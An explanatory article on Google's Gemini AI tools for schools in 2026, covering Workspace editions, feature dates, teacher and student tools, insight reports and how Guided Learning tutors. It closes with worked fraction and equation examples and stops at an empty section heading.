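# Google's Gemini Tools for Schools: the October 2026 Launch and Its Reception

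## What did Google launch, and where does it fit among its school products?

Google's Gemini tools for schools put Gemini, the company's family of AI models, inside the software teachers use to set work and students use to hand it in. Teachers can use the tools to draft lessons, marking criteria and feedback. Students can turn course materials into quizzes, flashcards and step-by-step lessons. Google first offered such tools to teachers in 2025, opened the student version to all ages in August 2026 and was still adding parts in November. The features arrived one at a time over most of 2026, and Google had announced most of them in June, though a trade magazine described them on 1 October as a wave of new features.

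### The software behind the tools

Google Workspace for Education is Google's software package for schools. It includes Docs, Drive, Gmail and Google Classroom, where teachers set, collect and mark schoolwork. The package comes in three editions, according to Control Alt Achieve's guide *Supercharge your Classroom with Google Workspace for Education Plus* (2026). Education Fundamentals is free. Education Standard is a paid edition with stronger security and analytics, and Education Plus includes everything in the other two plus extra teaching tools. Schools without Plus can get some of its tools by buying the Teaching and Learning add-on. Schools can also buy Google AI Pro for Education, which puts Gemini into Docs, Gmail, Sheets and other office programs.

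A Chromebook is a laptop that runs Google's operating system, ChromeOS. Other companies build most of them. Google's *Launch Guide* (2026), a June catalogue of new school products, lists ten new Chromebooks from six manufacturers, including Acer, Dell and Lenovo. It also covers the AI features, at least one of which works only in classrooms where everyone has a Chromebook.

Students sign in to all this with a managed account, which the school creates and the school's administrator configures. A personal account is one that people open for themselves. Google promises schools that the core Workspace services carry no advertising. Search and YouTube are not core services, and whether a student can reach them from a school account depends on the settings. Google sometimes gives a feature to personal accounts months before schools get it.

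Gemini is the name of both the AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. Schools use it in two ways, which have confusingly similar names. *Gemini in Classroom* is a set of AI functions that teachers and students open from a tab inside Classroom. With the *Classroom app in Gemini*, users stay in the chatbot and give it access to their Classroom courses, so that its answers can take account of real assignments and grades.

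The two kinds of notebook are also easy to confuse. Gemini Notebook is a separate Google tool that turns sources a student chooses, such as course readings, into summaries, flashcards or an audio discussion. It was called NotebookLM until the summer of 2026, and most of Google's documents from that year still use the old name. Outwood's *Digital updates* (2026), a bulletin from an English school trust, announced the change to staff in September and said that existing notebooks and shared links would keep working. A *study notebook* is a feature of the Gemini chatbot that starts with a diagnostic quiz and builds a plan of short lessons from the results. Guided Learning, the feature Google advertises most heavily to schools, is a mode in which Gemini asks questions and offers steps instead of giving the finished answer.

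Google Search has its own AI functions. AI Overviews are generated summaries above the links, and AI Mode is a chat that replaces the links. (Google also uses the name AI Overviews for summaries in Drive and Gmail, which are part of the paid AI Pro product.) Search is not a school product, but students use it from school accounts, and in November Google announced access rules for both Search and Gemini on those accounts.

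### The October report and the actual dates

The report of an October launch comes from Adam Stone, who wrote in EdTech Magazine's *Google Launches New AI Tools Purpose-Built for Education* on 1 October 2026 that Google had rolled out "a wave of new artificial intelligence features" centred on Classroom. CDW, which publishes the magazine, sells schools computers and software, including Google products, and the word "Google" in the article's first sentence links to CDW's sales page for the brand. Because CDW makes money when schools buy Google products, the article is better read as a trade notice than as independent reporting.

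Stone opened with two examples. The first was bringing Classroom information directly into Gemini, which the Classroom app in Gemini had done since June, more than three months before the article appeared. The second was AI-powered scaffolding. Scaffolding is a teachers' term for support that takes a learner through a problem in stages. This example is probably Guided Learning, which had been in the Gemini chatbot since August 2025, but which Google only began to roll out as part of Classroom on 3 November 2026, about a month after the article.

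The magazine's summary line describes tools that use classroom materials, student insights and learning science. Google had also offered much the same thing on 25 June, in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026), which described AI activities that draw on materials a teacher selects and show the teacher how each student is getting on. Brittany Mennuti, who leads the Classroom product at Google, wrote the post to accompany ISTELive, a large American educational technology conference held in Orlando that month. Google had made earlier announcements in January at Bett, the equivalent trade show in London.

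Google announces features at trade shows, then posts the release details for administrators on a separate blog, Workspace Updates, and the dates do not always agree. For example, the headlines alone could suggest that the Classroom app in Gemini launched three times. Google's *Bett 2026* (2026) included "a new connected Classroom app" among the January news. The administrators' notice, Google's *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026), is dated 18 June. A week later, Mennuti wrote that Google was launching the app "today".

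In the June catalogue, Google marked the teacher and student versions of the redesigned Classroom homepage as available globally, yet on Workspace Updates Google (2026) described the homepage as coming soon, with a rollout from 27 July. Even a firm date only marks when a rollout starts. When Google updated Gemini in Classroom in April, Google (2026) warned administrators that the change might take more than 15 days to appear after 13 April. For the August expansion to younger students, the wait was one to three days.

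The table lists the main features of 2026. Most of the dates and editions come from Google. The entry on feedback is based on Control Alt Achieve. The September date for study notebooks comes from Digital Matters' *Gemini in Classroom Is Now On for Students of All Ages* (2026), a guide for school IT staff. The November entries draw on Rojas's *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (2026), a news report for the technology site GCN.

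| Feature | Announced | Available | For whom | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy's Writing Coach, running on Gemini models | 21 January (Bett) | On announcement | US grades 7–12, with a trial version for grades 5–6 | Khan Academy's own product |
| AI-suggested feedback on written work | February | February | Teachers | Education Plus |
| Classroom app in Gemini | 21 January (Bett), again in June | 18 June | Users over 18, in English | All |
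| Rubric generator in the assignment form | June | June | Teachers, in English | Plus or Teaching and Learning add-on; Google's August notice lists Fundamentals, Standard and Plus |
| Study notebooks | 25 June (ISTELive) | 25 June on personal accounts (over 18); September on school accounts | Students of all ages on school accounts | All |
| Practice ACT and GRE tests in Gemini | 25 June | Promised for the following weeks | Applicants to colleges and graduate schools | All |
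| Study notebooks and Gemini Notebook activities that a teacher assigns | 25 June | Promised for "the coming months" | Teachers and their classes | All |
| Screen lock that keeps students in Guided Learning | 25 June | Planned for July | Classes in which the teacher and every student have Chromebooks | Plus or Teaching and Learning add-on |
| Redesigned Classroom homepage | June | From 27 July | Teachers, students and administrators | All |
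| Gemini in Classroom for students of all ages | 25 June, details on 4 August | 10 August on the web, 17 August on mobile | Students whose school has switched on the services involved | Fundamentals, Standard and Plus |
| Guided Learning as a part of Classroom | 25 June, again on 3 November | From 3 November | Schools that have already enabled Gemini | All |
| Guided Learning in Search | 3 November | Pilot later in November | Selected US schools | Pilot only |

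None of these rows has an October date. The best candidate for a launch date is 10 August, when the tools reached children. Google had started with teachers more than a year earlier, in 2025. The Decoder's *Google brings Gemini for Education and Gemini in Classroom AI tools* reported more than 30 AI features for teachers, from audio lessons to presentations. The features ran on LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had adapted for teaching. In November 2025 Google added a student version with flashcards, practice quizzes, study guides and Guided Learning, but only for higher-education students aged 18 or over (Google, 2025).

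In its notice of 4 August, Google (2026) removed that age limit and opened the Gemini tab to "K-12 and higher education students of all ages" (K-12 is American schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school). But a student sees the tab only if the school has left Gemini in Classroom on, which is the default, and has also given that student access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Education Week (2026) likewise told its readers in American schools that Gemini would stay off for students wherever a district had switched it off. Schools can also limit access by age. According to Outwood's September bulletin, only years 10 to 13 get the Gemini tab, which in England are students aged roughly 14 to 18.

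*Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), the 3 November announcement by Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, introduced Guided Learning in Classroom and in Search, along with new controls for schools. Rojas reported that the Classroom version was rolling out to every Google Classroom worldwide, but added that it begins with schools that have already enabled Gemini. The Search version is a pilot in the United States. The new controls will keep the AI tools off for K-12 accounts until an administrator turns them on. They had not taken effect in November, and Google expects to introduce them in early 2027.

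### What is free and what costs money

A school that pays Google nothing gets most of the AI that students use. The June catalogue labels the Gemini tab, study notebooks, Guided Learning in Classroom and the practice tests "all editions", along with the Classroom app for teachers. Google charges mainly for help with teachers' routine work and closer control of the lesson. Suggested feedback on essays requires Plus. Schools need either Plus or the Teaching and Learning add-on for tailored suggestions, which draft a check-in email or a catch-up plan from a teacher's class data, and for add-ons that bring the study-card service Quizlet and the plagiarism checker Turnitin into Classroom.

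Some products have features split between the free and paid editions. For example, Read Along, which helps young children with words as they read aloud, was extended to the free edition in 2026. The free edition includes the reading help and gives teachers some information about the child's reading, but only the paid editions let them see progress over time and export the data.

The limits on the screen lock are more awkward, because Google argues that Guided Learning makes students think instead of giving them the answer, and the lock keeps a class in that mode during a lesson. Schools on the free edition can offer students Gemini but cannot use the lock, and neither can paying schools whose students bring a mixture of laptops. Administrators in every edition can still switch off Gemini in Classroom altogether, which gives free schools a blunter form of control.

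Google AI Pro for Education is a separate product that writes first drafts in Docs, summarizes in Gmail, takes meeting notes, fills in spreadsheets, and makes video with the Gemini Omni model. Nearly all of its office functions are for users over 18, so it is a product for staff and university students. At Bett in January, Google said it would make Gemini in Workspace available to more teachers and students at no additional cost, but the June catalogue still lists many functions that only AI Pro customers get.

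The editions that include a given tool can change. In June, the rubric generator, which drafts the grid of criteria a teacher marks against, was for Plus and the add-on. By August, Google (2026) listed Fundamentals, Standard and Plus in a notice on its rubric tools. A school that reads only the June catalogue may think it has to pay for a tool it already has.

### Links to Canvas, Schoology and Moodle

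Classroom is a learning management system, software that holds a school's courses, assignments and marks. Its competitors include Instructure's Canvas, PowerSchool's Schoology and the open-source Moodle. Google also offers its AI to schools that use these systems through Gemini LTI, a connector that places the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook inside them. LTI stands for Learning Tools Interoperability, a common standard for adding outside tools to such software. In January, Google (2026) listed Moodle as coming soon, and by June its list included all three systems.

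Google's AI works more fully with some school systems than with others. In June, a teacher on Schoology could pick class materials for a Gemini Notebook activity without uploading anything, and Canvas was to get the same feature soon. A teacher on Moodle had to upload each source by hand. Google also promised that teachers on Canvas and Schoology would be able to see how individual students were doing in Gemini Notebook within months, but it made no such promise for Moodle. Mennuti wrote that the full set of teacher-led activities would come to the other systems in stages, starting with Gemini Notebook. A school on Canvas can use Google's AI, but it gets the features that depend on class context later than a school on Classroom does.

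Google plans a second connector that works in the opposite direction, opening Classroom to other companies' software. It will use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI programs to fetch information from outside sources. An educational technology company could then build a separate tool that refers to a teacher's Classroom courses. In June, Google said only that this connector, like the first, would arrive in the coming months. Together, the connectors would make Google's AI useful to schools that have never adopted Classroom and help schools that prefer another company's AI get more out of Classroom.

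### Partners, training and reach

Khan Academy, a nonprofit best known for its free online lessons, is Google's closest partner in this field. Google's *Collaborating with Khan Academy to build the best AI tools for learners* announced a partnership in which Khan Academy uses Gemini models in its own reading and writing tools. Writing Coach takes students through outlining, drafting and revising an essay, and teachers can limit it to giving feedback. It handles persuasive, expository and literary analysis essays, according to THE Journal's *Khan Academy Partners with Google to Integrate Gemini* (2026). The companion Reading Coach, for grades 5 to 12, had not yet been released at that point. It is meant to ask students questions about a text as they read, then report to the teacher on each student and the class.

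More tools followed for the new school year. On 27 August, Carter (2026) announced interactive visual aids and practice materials that teachers control in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*. According to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*, its AI tutor Khanmigo can now identify when a picture might help a student with mathematics or science and have Gemini produce a diagram that the student can manipulate. Sal Khan, the founder, credited the speed of the work to fellows from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, so Google gave Khan Academy engineering help as well as the use of a model. The tools carry Khan Academy's name and are not part of Workspace or its editions.

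The Princeton Review, which prepares students for entrance exams, supplies content for practice tests in Gemini. Google announced full-length practice SATs in January. In June it announced practice tests for the ACT, another test for American college applicants, and the GRE, for graduate schools, with a practice version of Brazil's ENEM to follow from a different partner, Akira. The tests are free for students, and Gemini breaks down the results by topic afterwards. Kirtikar and Walport (2026), in *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning*, expected the ACT and GRE tests "in the coming weeks", but Google's *ISTE 2026* (2026), published the same day, listed the Princeton Review partnership as coming in the following months.

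Google also trains teachers through the Google AI Educator Series, a programme of courses it developed with ISTE+ASCD, the educators' association behind the ISTELive conference. Jennie Magiera, Google's head of education impact, told ABC7 News that plenty of AI training already existed but teachers "just couldn't get to it", so Google had concentrated on the format (*Google's Global Head of Education Impact details new AI courses for teachers*, 2026). In September, Magiera announced further sessions (*Start the year AI-ready with the Google AI Educator Series*, 2026).

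Google says it wants to make the training available to all 6 million educators in the United States. It also pays ISTE+ASCD, its partner in teacher training and the host of its main American showcase for schools, to study the use of AI in assessing students. In addition, it funds aiEDU to help districts with many low-income pupils plan for AI. These ties are not hidden, but school leaders who take advice on AI from such bodies should know about them.

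Google says more than 150 million students and teachers use Classroom, according to Education Week. That total includes many people who only collect and hand in assignments there, as well as people at schools that have kept the AI switched off, so it doesn't show how many use Gemini in Classroom.

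## What can teachers do with the tools?

Teachers can use Google's tools to draft lessons, marking criteria and feedback, ask questions about a class, and set AI activities for students. Some of the tools use much more information about the class than others. A quiz generator may be given only a topic, while the Classroom app in Gemini can read assignments and grades, and the reports on AI activities draw on what students typed. Teachers need to check different things depending on which information the tool used.

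### Asking Gemini about a class

To use the Classroom app in Gemini, a teacher adds "@Classroom" to a request in the Gemini chatbot. Gemini may also check Classroom without the tag if the request seems to need it. Gemini can use current and archived classes, including their assignments, materials and grades. In its guide for educators, Google suggests asking which topics had the lowest scores, who missed yesterday's deadline, who handed in a blank file, or how long a unit took to teach last year.

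Gemini works better with specific requests. If a teacher asks what students need help with in science, the request doesn't specify which class or weeks to cover, or whether to look at grades or attendance. Google recommends naming the class, limiting the request to the last three assignments, and asking for the two concepts students missed and an activity to review them.

Gemini's progress summaries use the grades in Classroom's own gradebook but not grades from add-ons such as Quizlet, a gap that a teacher could easily overlook. If a teacher sets most quizzes through an add-on, a summary of the weakest topics could miss most of the evidence.

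Even a complete gradebook doesn't show why students lost marks. Google's sample prompts include requests for the concepts students missed, but the guide doesn't explain how Gemini identifies them, so it makes sense to read some of the students' work before reteaching a topic. Teachers can give the analysis a firmer basis by tagging assignments with official learning standards, which Classroom supports for eight countries, and viewing results by standard. Gemini has no information on what a particular state exam covers, so Google advises pasting the required topics into the prompt.

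Teachers can also ask Gemini for differentiated materials, which are versions of the same work for students with different needs. It can rewrite a reading at a lower grade level, split long instructions into numbered steps, or plan printable work for a student without a computer. The teacher has to check that the easier version still teaches the same thing. Google suggests asking Gemini to bold the facts it kept, which makes them easier to compare with the original. Another sample prompt sorts a class into three project groups using the last maths test. This takes seconds, but a student who was ill on the day of the test could end up in the wrong group.

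The app can also draft assignments and announcements for one or more classes. Google's guide gives a made-up example of a teacher who needs a substitute at short notice. The teacher asks Gemini which concepts need reteaching, has it turn the answer into a 60-minute lesson plan, and then has it draft a notice for three classes. Students don't see the notice until the teacher posts or schedules it.

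Google said in its June notice that the app cannot enter grades, send private feedback, delete assignments or create rubrics, yet the guide includes a prompt asking for a rubric. Most likely Gemini can write the criteria in the chat but cannot attach them to an assignment as a working rubric.

### Lesson plans, quizzes and rubrics

The Gemini tab in Classroom contains ready-made generators, so teachers don't have to write a whole prompt. Google's help page lists more than a dozen. The lesson-plan tool produces learning objectives and an outline, and another tool suggests lesson openings that teachers can tailor to students' interests. Some tools take a text the teacher supplies and simplify it for a given reading level, write comprehension questions about it or translate it.

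These generators mostly work from what the teacher types or uploads. In its June catalogue, Google promised that teachers would also be able to select class materials inside the tab, which should bring the results closer to what the class has covered. Teachers are responsible for checking the output and for making sure they have the right to use any copyrighted text they upload.

The tool for common misconceptions offers ways to correct mistakes that students often make about a topic, so a teacher can use it before the class has done any work. It doesn't report which mistakes a particular class made, so after a test the teacher would still have to compare its list with the students' papers.

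Teachers can get quiz questions from the Gemini tab or use a fuller generator in Google Forms, which requires a paid edition or add-on. In Forms, the teacher describes the quiz and can point Gemini to documents, slides or PDFs in Drive. Gemini writes the questions and fills in the correct answers, according to Google's August notice. The teacher can then preview and edit the quiz. The answer key deserves the closest check, because one wrong entry would cause every correct response to that question to be marked wrong.

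When a teacher sets an assignment, Gemini can read it and propose criteria for a rubric, which the teacher edits before adding them. It can also convert an old rubric file into one that works in Classroom, or draft a new one in the Gemini tab for export to Docs or Sheets. Teachers should check that the levels are different enough to tell apart when marking and that the criteria reward what the class has been learning, because a rubric can look complete and still give half the marks to presentation.

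Other starter prompts in the tab open the Gemini chatbot with part of the request already written. In April, Google (2026) listed prompts for turning an activity into a game and for drafting strong and weak sample answers. In June, Google (2026) added infographics, comic strips and slide decks for a chosen concept and grade level. Teachers need to check the labels and proportions in generated pictures as well as the text.

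### Suggested comments on written work

The feedback tool needs more care, because Gemini reads a student's writing and its comments may reach that student. Google (2026) announced the tool in January for writing assignments. According to the help page, Gemini drafts comments for the teacher to review, based on the student's text, the grade level and any focus the teacher sets, such as the use of evidence. Schools can get the tool with either the Teaching and Learning add-on or Education Plus.

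A teacher has to read the student's work to know whether Gemini's comments are right, so it is safer to use the tool to save time on typing than on reading. Gemini might suggest adding evidence that is already in the next paragraph, or praise a confident claim that is false. The help page's list of inputs doesn't include the assignment's rubric or the student's earlier drafts, so a suggestion could also conflict with the rubric or repeat advice the student has already followed. Teachers can reduce the risk of a conflict by entering one of the rubric's criteria as the focus.

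### Activities that students do with the AI

In a teacher-led activity, students talk directly to the AI, which works from materials the teacher chooses. Google added these activities to Classroom in September 2025 with two tools, Gemini Notebook (then called NotebookLM) and Gems (Google, 2025). A Gem is a custom version of Gemini that a teacher sets up for a particular job, such as quizzing students. Google added Guided Learning activities in November 2026 and has promised study notebooks that teachers can assign.

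The table compares the three kinds of tool now in use. The details of notebooks and Gems come from Google's help page on creating them. Those for Guided Learning come from *Guided Learning and Support in Google Classroom* (Brayall, 2026), a walk-through on Londonderry High School's digital-learning blog.

| | Gemini Notebook | Gem | Guided Learning activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Up to 50 sources | Up to 10 documents | Up to 5 documents |
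| What the teacher controls | Sources and prepared study aids | Sources and instructions | Sources only |
| What students do | Ask questions and use the study aids | Chat with the custom version | Ask questions and get guiding questions back |
| What the teacher sees | Usage, transcripts, class and student insights | Who opened it and who started a conversation | Transcripts, class and student insights |

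The teacher creates a notebook on the Classwork page and ticks the class materials it should use. The teacher can then add study aids, such as an audio discussion, before assigning it. Students can ask the notebook questions and use the prepared aids, but they can't add sources or generate new aids. They can read every source in the notebook, including any answer sheet, even if they don't have access to the teacher's original file. To remove students' access to the notebook, the teacher has to change its sharing settings, because deleting the Classroom post doesn't remove it.

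Brayall's example of a Guided Learning activity used a study guide for the US citizenship exam, which the school's civics classes had recently taken. The teacher sets up the activity as an assignment if everyone must do it, or as material if it is optional help, then clicks "Guided learning" and attaches the documents. A preview lets the teacher try the activity as a student would. When students open the activity, a notice tells them that their teacher can see their responses. They then ask questions, and Gemini leads them towards the answers by asking questions in return.

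Brayall's main complaint was that teachers can't give the activity instructions, such as to reveal the answer after a certain number of wrong attempts. They can only choose its sources. Teachers can give a Gem such instructions, but they see much less about how students used it. Google promised insights for both Gems and notebooks in January, but its help page describes full insights only for notebooks. From June 2027 at the earliest, Google will turn Gems into "skills" in the Gemini app, which users will have to switch on themselves.

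### What student insights measure

Google uses the word "insight" for two different kinds of report. The older kind comes from grades and records of submitted work. In June 2025, Google (2025) began showing teachers alerts about students who might need support. According to Neowin's *Google introduces new analytics tools in Classroom*, a score below 70% or an approaching deadline could trigger an alert, and another alert flagged students who had handed in over half their assignments late in the past month. Teachers can quickly check such alerts against the gradebook.

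The insights on AI activities are summaries that an AI model writes from students' conversations. Google's help page explains how they work for notebooks, and Guided Learning activities may differ in the details. For notebooks, the model uses only what students type into the chat, not their use of quizzes, flashcards or audio, so failing a practice quiz would not affect the summary. The summaries also exclude chats from before 19 October 2026. If students write more than Google's usage limits allow, the teacher gets transcripts but no summary.

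A class insight shows how many students opened the notebook or started a conversation, summarizes what they used it for and gives a sample of common themes. These can include strengths, frequent questions and areas where students may need support. The teacher can open a theme to see example questions and the conversations they came from. A student insight shows when one student last opened the notebook and last used a study aid, and it summarizes that student's conversations.

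A class insight can miss a student whose problem is unusual, because it summarizes themes that several students share. A student insight may depend on only a few typed lines, so one careless answer can distort it. Before trusting either kind of summary, the teacher should check how much conversation it is based on.

In June, Google (2026) promised "clear insights into what students actually understand". The help page, however, warns that the summaries can contain mistakes, tells teachers to check them against transcripts and students' work, and rules out using them for assessment or placement. This caution fits the data better than the promise does, because what a student asks and types in a conversation is useful evidence but can differ a good deal from what the student knows.

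If only six students in a class of 28 type anything, a "common" question may be common only among those six. A lucky guess can look like a strength, as can a correct answer that came from a parent, a friend or another chatbot. A curious student who asks a lot of questions may look weaker than one who says nothing. Some students may keep their most basic questions to themselves because they know their teacher can read the chat. Students can also delete conversations from the transcripts the teacher sees.

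eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* pointed out in June that districts would have to decide how these signals to teachers fit their own policies. Google's warning about placement gives them a starting point. A school could let teachers use insights to plan the next lesson, for example, but not to move a student into a lower set.

### An illustration: adding fractions

The numbers and results in this example are invented. A teacher has 26 students aged 13 who are learning to add fractions with different denominators. The school lets them use Gemini.

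The teacher asks the Classroom app which of the last three assignments had the lowest scores. Gemini picks out a fractions quiz with an average of 58%. In the gradebook, the teacher finds that four of the scores are zeros for absent students. Without them, the average is about 69%, so the problem is smaller than it looked.

Next, the teacher tries the misconceptions tool. It suggests that students may be adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, which turns 2/3 + 1/4 into 3/7 instead of 11/12. The teacher checks the quiz papers and finds that mistake on several.

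The teacher then creates a Guided Learning activity with a sheet of worked examples and a set of practice questions, leaving out the answer sheet. In the preview, the teacher plays a student and enters 3/7. A helpful reply would be to ask whether the total can be smaller than 2/3, one of the numbers being added. If Gemini only repeats the rule for finding a common denominator, the teacher can add a better worked example and test again, but can't instruct Gemini to ask that question.

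By the next morning, 20 students have opened the activity and 14 have typed something. The class insight lists common denominators as an area to support. The teacher reads the conversations and finds that five students asked about them. That is a good reason to look further, but the insight doesn't cover the 12 students who typed nothing. One student's page lists adding fractions as a strength, based on a transcript with six correct answers in a row and no working.

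So the teacher begins the lesson with one question on paper, 3/5 + 1/2, and asks everyone to show their working. Seventeen students get 11/10. Seven write 4/7, making the same mistake as before, and two make other errors. The student with six correct answers online is among the seven. The teacher works with the nine who got it wrong while the others go on to harder problems, then asks the Classroom app to draft a short follow-up exercise. The teacher corrects one question in the draft and assigns the exercise to the nine.

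### Keeping a class in Guided Learning

During a lesson, teachers can control students' Chromebooks with Class tools. Its Focus Mode locks students' screens to what the teacher has chosen, and Mennuti gave the example of a notebook of approved research sources. The newer Guided Learning switch locks students to that Gemini mode, so they can't ask the ordinary chatbot for the answer.

Class tools also let the teacher see students' work as it happens. Chrome Unboxed described another function that shows one student's screen on the main classroom display, if the teacher's device is connected to the display by cable or wirelessly. A teacher could use this to discuss a good question a student asked Gemini, though some students would want the teacher to get their permission first.

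Class tools require a paid licence and Chromebooks for the whole class. Mansel-Pleydell wrote in *tech for today*, a newsletter from an Ohio school technology service, that the school must also manage the students' machines. Schools without these can still assign Guided Learning activities. Even with the lock on, a student can get the answer on a phone, and Google designed the lock for class time, not homework.

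### What teachers say about time and quality

Google presents most of these tools as ways to save time, but its documents for teachers include few measurements. The guide to the Classroom app promises that teachers can "reclaim your time" and includes prompts from working educators, but gives no figures for the hours they saved. The June catalogue says one feature fills in spreadsheets nine times faster than manual entry, based on a study with 95 participants. The task was to fill 100 cells in Google Sheets, so the result may interest a school office, but it isn't evidence that the tools speed up lesson planning or feedback. The catalogue also doesn't report how many errors each method produced.

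Brayall's independent account shows a Guided Learning activity being built and previewed. Brayall thought it was "super helpful for students" and not much extra work for teachers, and especially liked being able to see what confused students most. But the post appeared on 4 December, only a month after the rollout began, and the civics classes had already taken their exam. Brayall didn't time the work or compare students' results with those of a class that didn't use the activity. Mansel-Pleydell also expected the tools to do much of the hard work, but was writing about Google's plans in July, before teachers had used most of the new features.

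Teachers will probably save the most time on jobs where they can check the result quickly. For example, they can check a list of missing assignments against the gradebook. Insights take longer to check. In the fractions example, reading 14 conversations at two minutes each would take 28 minutes, while a single question on paper would take about five minutes of class time and cover all 26 students.

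## What do students get, and how does Guided Learning work?

Students get their own version of the Gemini tab in Classroom, with study tools instead of the teacher's planning tools. A picture that Kirtikar and Walport published in June shows cards for learning help, quizzes, flashcards, study guides, image creation and Gemini Notebook. Most of these can start from the student's own coursework. Google's case for giving children AI rests mainly on Guided Learning, which it designed to make them do the thinking themselves, though students can usually switch it off.

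### Studying from class materials

The starter prompts save students from describing their homework to a chatbot. A student clicks on one, then chooses a class and an assignment. Gemini then receives the assignment's title, the teacher's instructions and the course materials, according to Google's August notice. A student writing up a photosynthesis experiment could get help with that report, including the headings the teacher wants, instead of general notes on photosynthesis. This depends on what the teacher has posted, so if the teacher explained the task aloud and handed out the worksheet on paper, Gemini gets little more than a title.

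"Learn with Gemini", a shortcut to similar help, appears on the redesigned Classroom homepage when a student hovers over an assignment under "Due Soon". The student can then ask for guided help or create a study guide, a practice quiz or flashcards. The shortcut is available only if the school has enabled both Gemini in Classroom and the Gemini app.

Students choose the course materials that Gemini uses to make flashcards and quizzes. The quizzes come with hints and feedback, according to Google's April notice. In the Gemini app, students can also take a quiz and then make flashcards from the results, which Google (2025) suggested as a way to find the subjects that need more attention. Students with access to Gemini Notebook can add their teacher's materials to it and make study guides, infographics or audio summaries, but they can't generate new study aids in a notebook the teacher assigns.

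These tools leave the student with different amounts of work. A flashcard is useful because the student tries to remember the answer before turning it over. With a study guide or an audio summary, Gemini chooses and condenses the main points, so the student misses much of the learning that comes from doing this while making notes. Listening to a summary is a reasonable way to revise a chapter, but a student who hasn't read the chapter may get only a vague idea of it.

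Study notebooks combine several of these functions into a course. After the diagnostic quiz, Gemini revises the planned lessons as the student takes more quizzes or adds material. eWeek reported that the progress page divides a goal into more than 100 objectives and sorts them into "Strengths", "Focus areas" and "Not started". Students can ask questions inside a lesson and use the same materials in Gemini Notebook.

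With that many objectives, the first version of the plan is bound to be rough. If the diagnostic quiz had 20 questions and each tested one objective, at least 80 objectives would go untested. Later quizzes can test the others, so a student who follows the plan for several weeks should get better recommendations than one who opens it the night before an exam. Kirtikar and Walport wrote that students who tested the notebooks praised them for finding gaps in their knowledge, but did not say how many students took part or report any test results.

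### What under-18s can use

On a school account, students under 18 can use all the tools described so far if their school has turned on the services behind them. The main exception is the Classroom app in Gemini, which is for users aged 18 and over. An adult student can use it to ask questions across several courses, while a 15-year-old has to start from an assignment or a set of materials in Classroom.

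Much of this was available to children before the August expansion. Google (2025) made the Gemini app available to school users of all ages in June 2025, with stricter content policies for those under 18, and added flashcards for under-18s that October. The main change in August 2026 was that younger students could start from their assignments inside Classroom. A school that allows the Gemini app has little say over the individual study tools, since Google gave administrators no separate control for the flashcard features.

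"Under 18" here refers to a setting on the account. In primary and secondary schools, Google gives users an age-restricted version of some services unless the administrator has marked them as 18 or over. So a student who turns 18 in the final year of school may stay on the restricted version until someone changes the setting. Universities start from the assumption that students are 18 or over and have to identify any who are not.

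### Productive struggle and the five principles

Google released Guided Learning in August 2025, eight days after OpenAI released a similar Study Mode for ChatGPT. At the launch, Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* described it as a switch in the Gemini chatbot's text box.

The mode is based on *productive struggle*, which means working on a problem that is hard but within reach. A student who can already solve simple equations gains little from solving ten more, but one who has never learned about negative numbers can't make progress on an equation full of them. A tutor tries to give just enough help to keep the student working between these extremes.

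Google's learning research team, LearnLM, judges its models against five principles of teaching. The table explains them and gives examples of what expert raters look for, taken from the rating form in *LearnLM* (2024), the team's paper on training Gemini to teach.

| Principle | Meaning | What raters look for |
|---|---|---|
| Manage cognitive load | Limit how much the student has to hold in mind at once | Manageable chunks in a logical order |
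| Inspire active learning | Have the student do something with the material | Questions that make the student think, and no answers given away too quickly |
| Deepen metacognition | Help students notice how their own thinking is going | Guidance that lets students find their own mistakes |
| Stimulate curiosity | Keep the student interested and willing to continue | A good response to frustration |
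| Adapt to the learner | Match the help to the student's level and needs | A change of approach when the student is stuck |

The form also includes a question about whether the tutor avoids withholding information unproductively. This can conflict with the instruction not to give answers away too quickly, and much of a tutor's skill is judging when to stop hinting. LearnLM sometimes waited too long. One expert who played a student in Google's tests complained that it was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them.

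### One equation, answered two ways

In this invented example, a 13-year-old asks Gemini for help with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5.

An ordinary chatbot would multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, then subtract 2x from both sides and add 12 to get x = 17. It might add that both sides then equal 39. The answer is correct and clear, and it is all a student needs to check finished work. But a student who doesn't understand brackets can copy it in ten seconds and be no better prepared for the next question.

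In Guided Learning, Gemini might begin by asking a student who is solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 what they would do with the bracket. If the student writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and concludes that x = 9, Gemini might ask them to put 9 back into the original equation rather than point out that the 3 must also multiply the 4. The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, so the student can see that the answer is wrong before being told what the mistake is.

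Gemini then suggests writing 3(x − 4) as three copies of x − 4 added together. The student counts three 4s, corrects the line to 3x − 12 and gets 17. To check the student's understanding, Gemini sets a similar problem, 2(x − 5) = x + 1, and this time the student gets 11 without help.

A less confident student might answer the opening question with "I don't know". A good next step would be to replace the x with a number and ask whether 3 × (10 − 4) equals 30 − 4. The student works out 18 and 26, sees that they differ and has something specific to explain. If that fails too, Gemini would do better to solve a similar equation in full and then return to the original than to rephrase the same question a fourth time, which would only annoy the student.

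All of this depends on Gemini detecting that 9 is wrong. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), the LearnLM team tested five models on maths-tutoring problems from Khan Academy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 87.4% accuracy. But its accuracy was 93.1% on students' correct answers and only 80.1% on their wrong ones, so it failed on about one mistake in five. Google's newer models may well do better. A missed mistake is a bigger problem in Guided Learning than in an ordinary chat, because the student may have no full solution to compare with their own.

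Guided Learning can also run a longer course of study. In *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, Meares (2025) described using it to learn Spanish. Gemini laid out a plan, explained and then tested each point, gave a recap, and suggested what to study next. It can add diagrams from a collection of images and find relevant YouTube videos. Google made it act like a friendly "study buddy" that uses emoji, because students said they would engage with a partner like that.

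### How Google gets a model to teach

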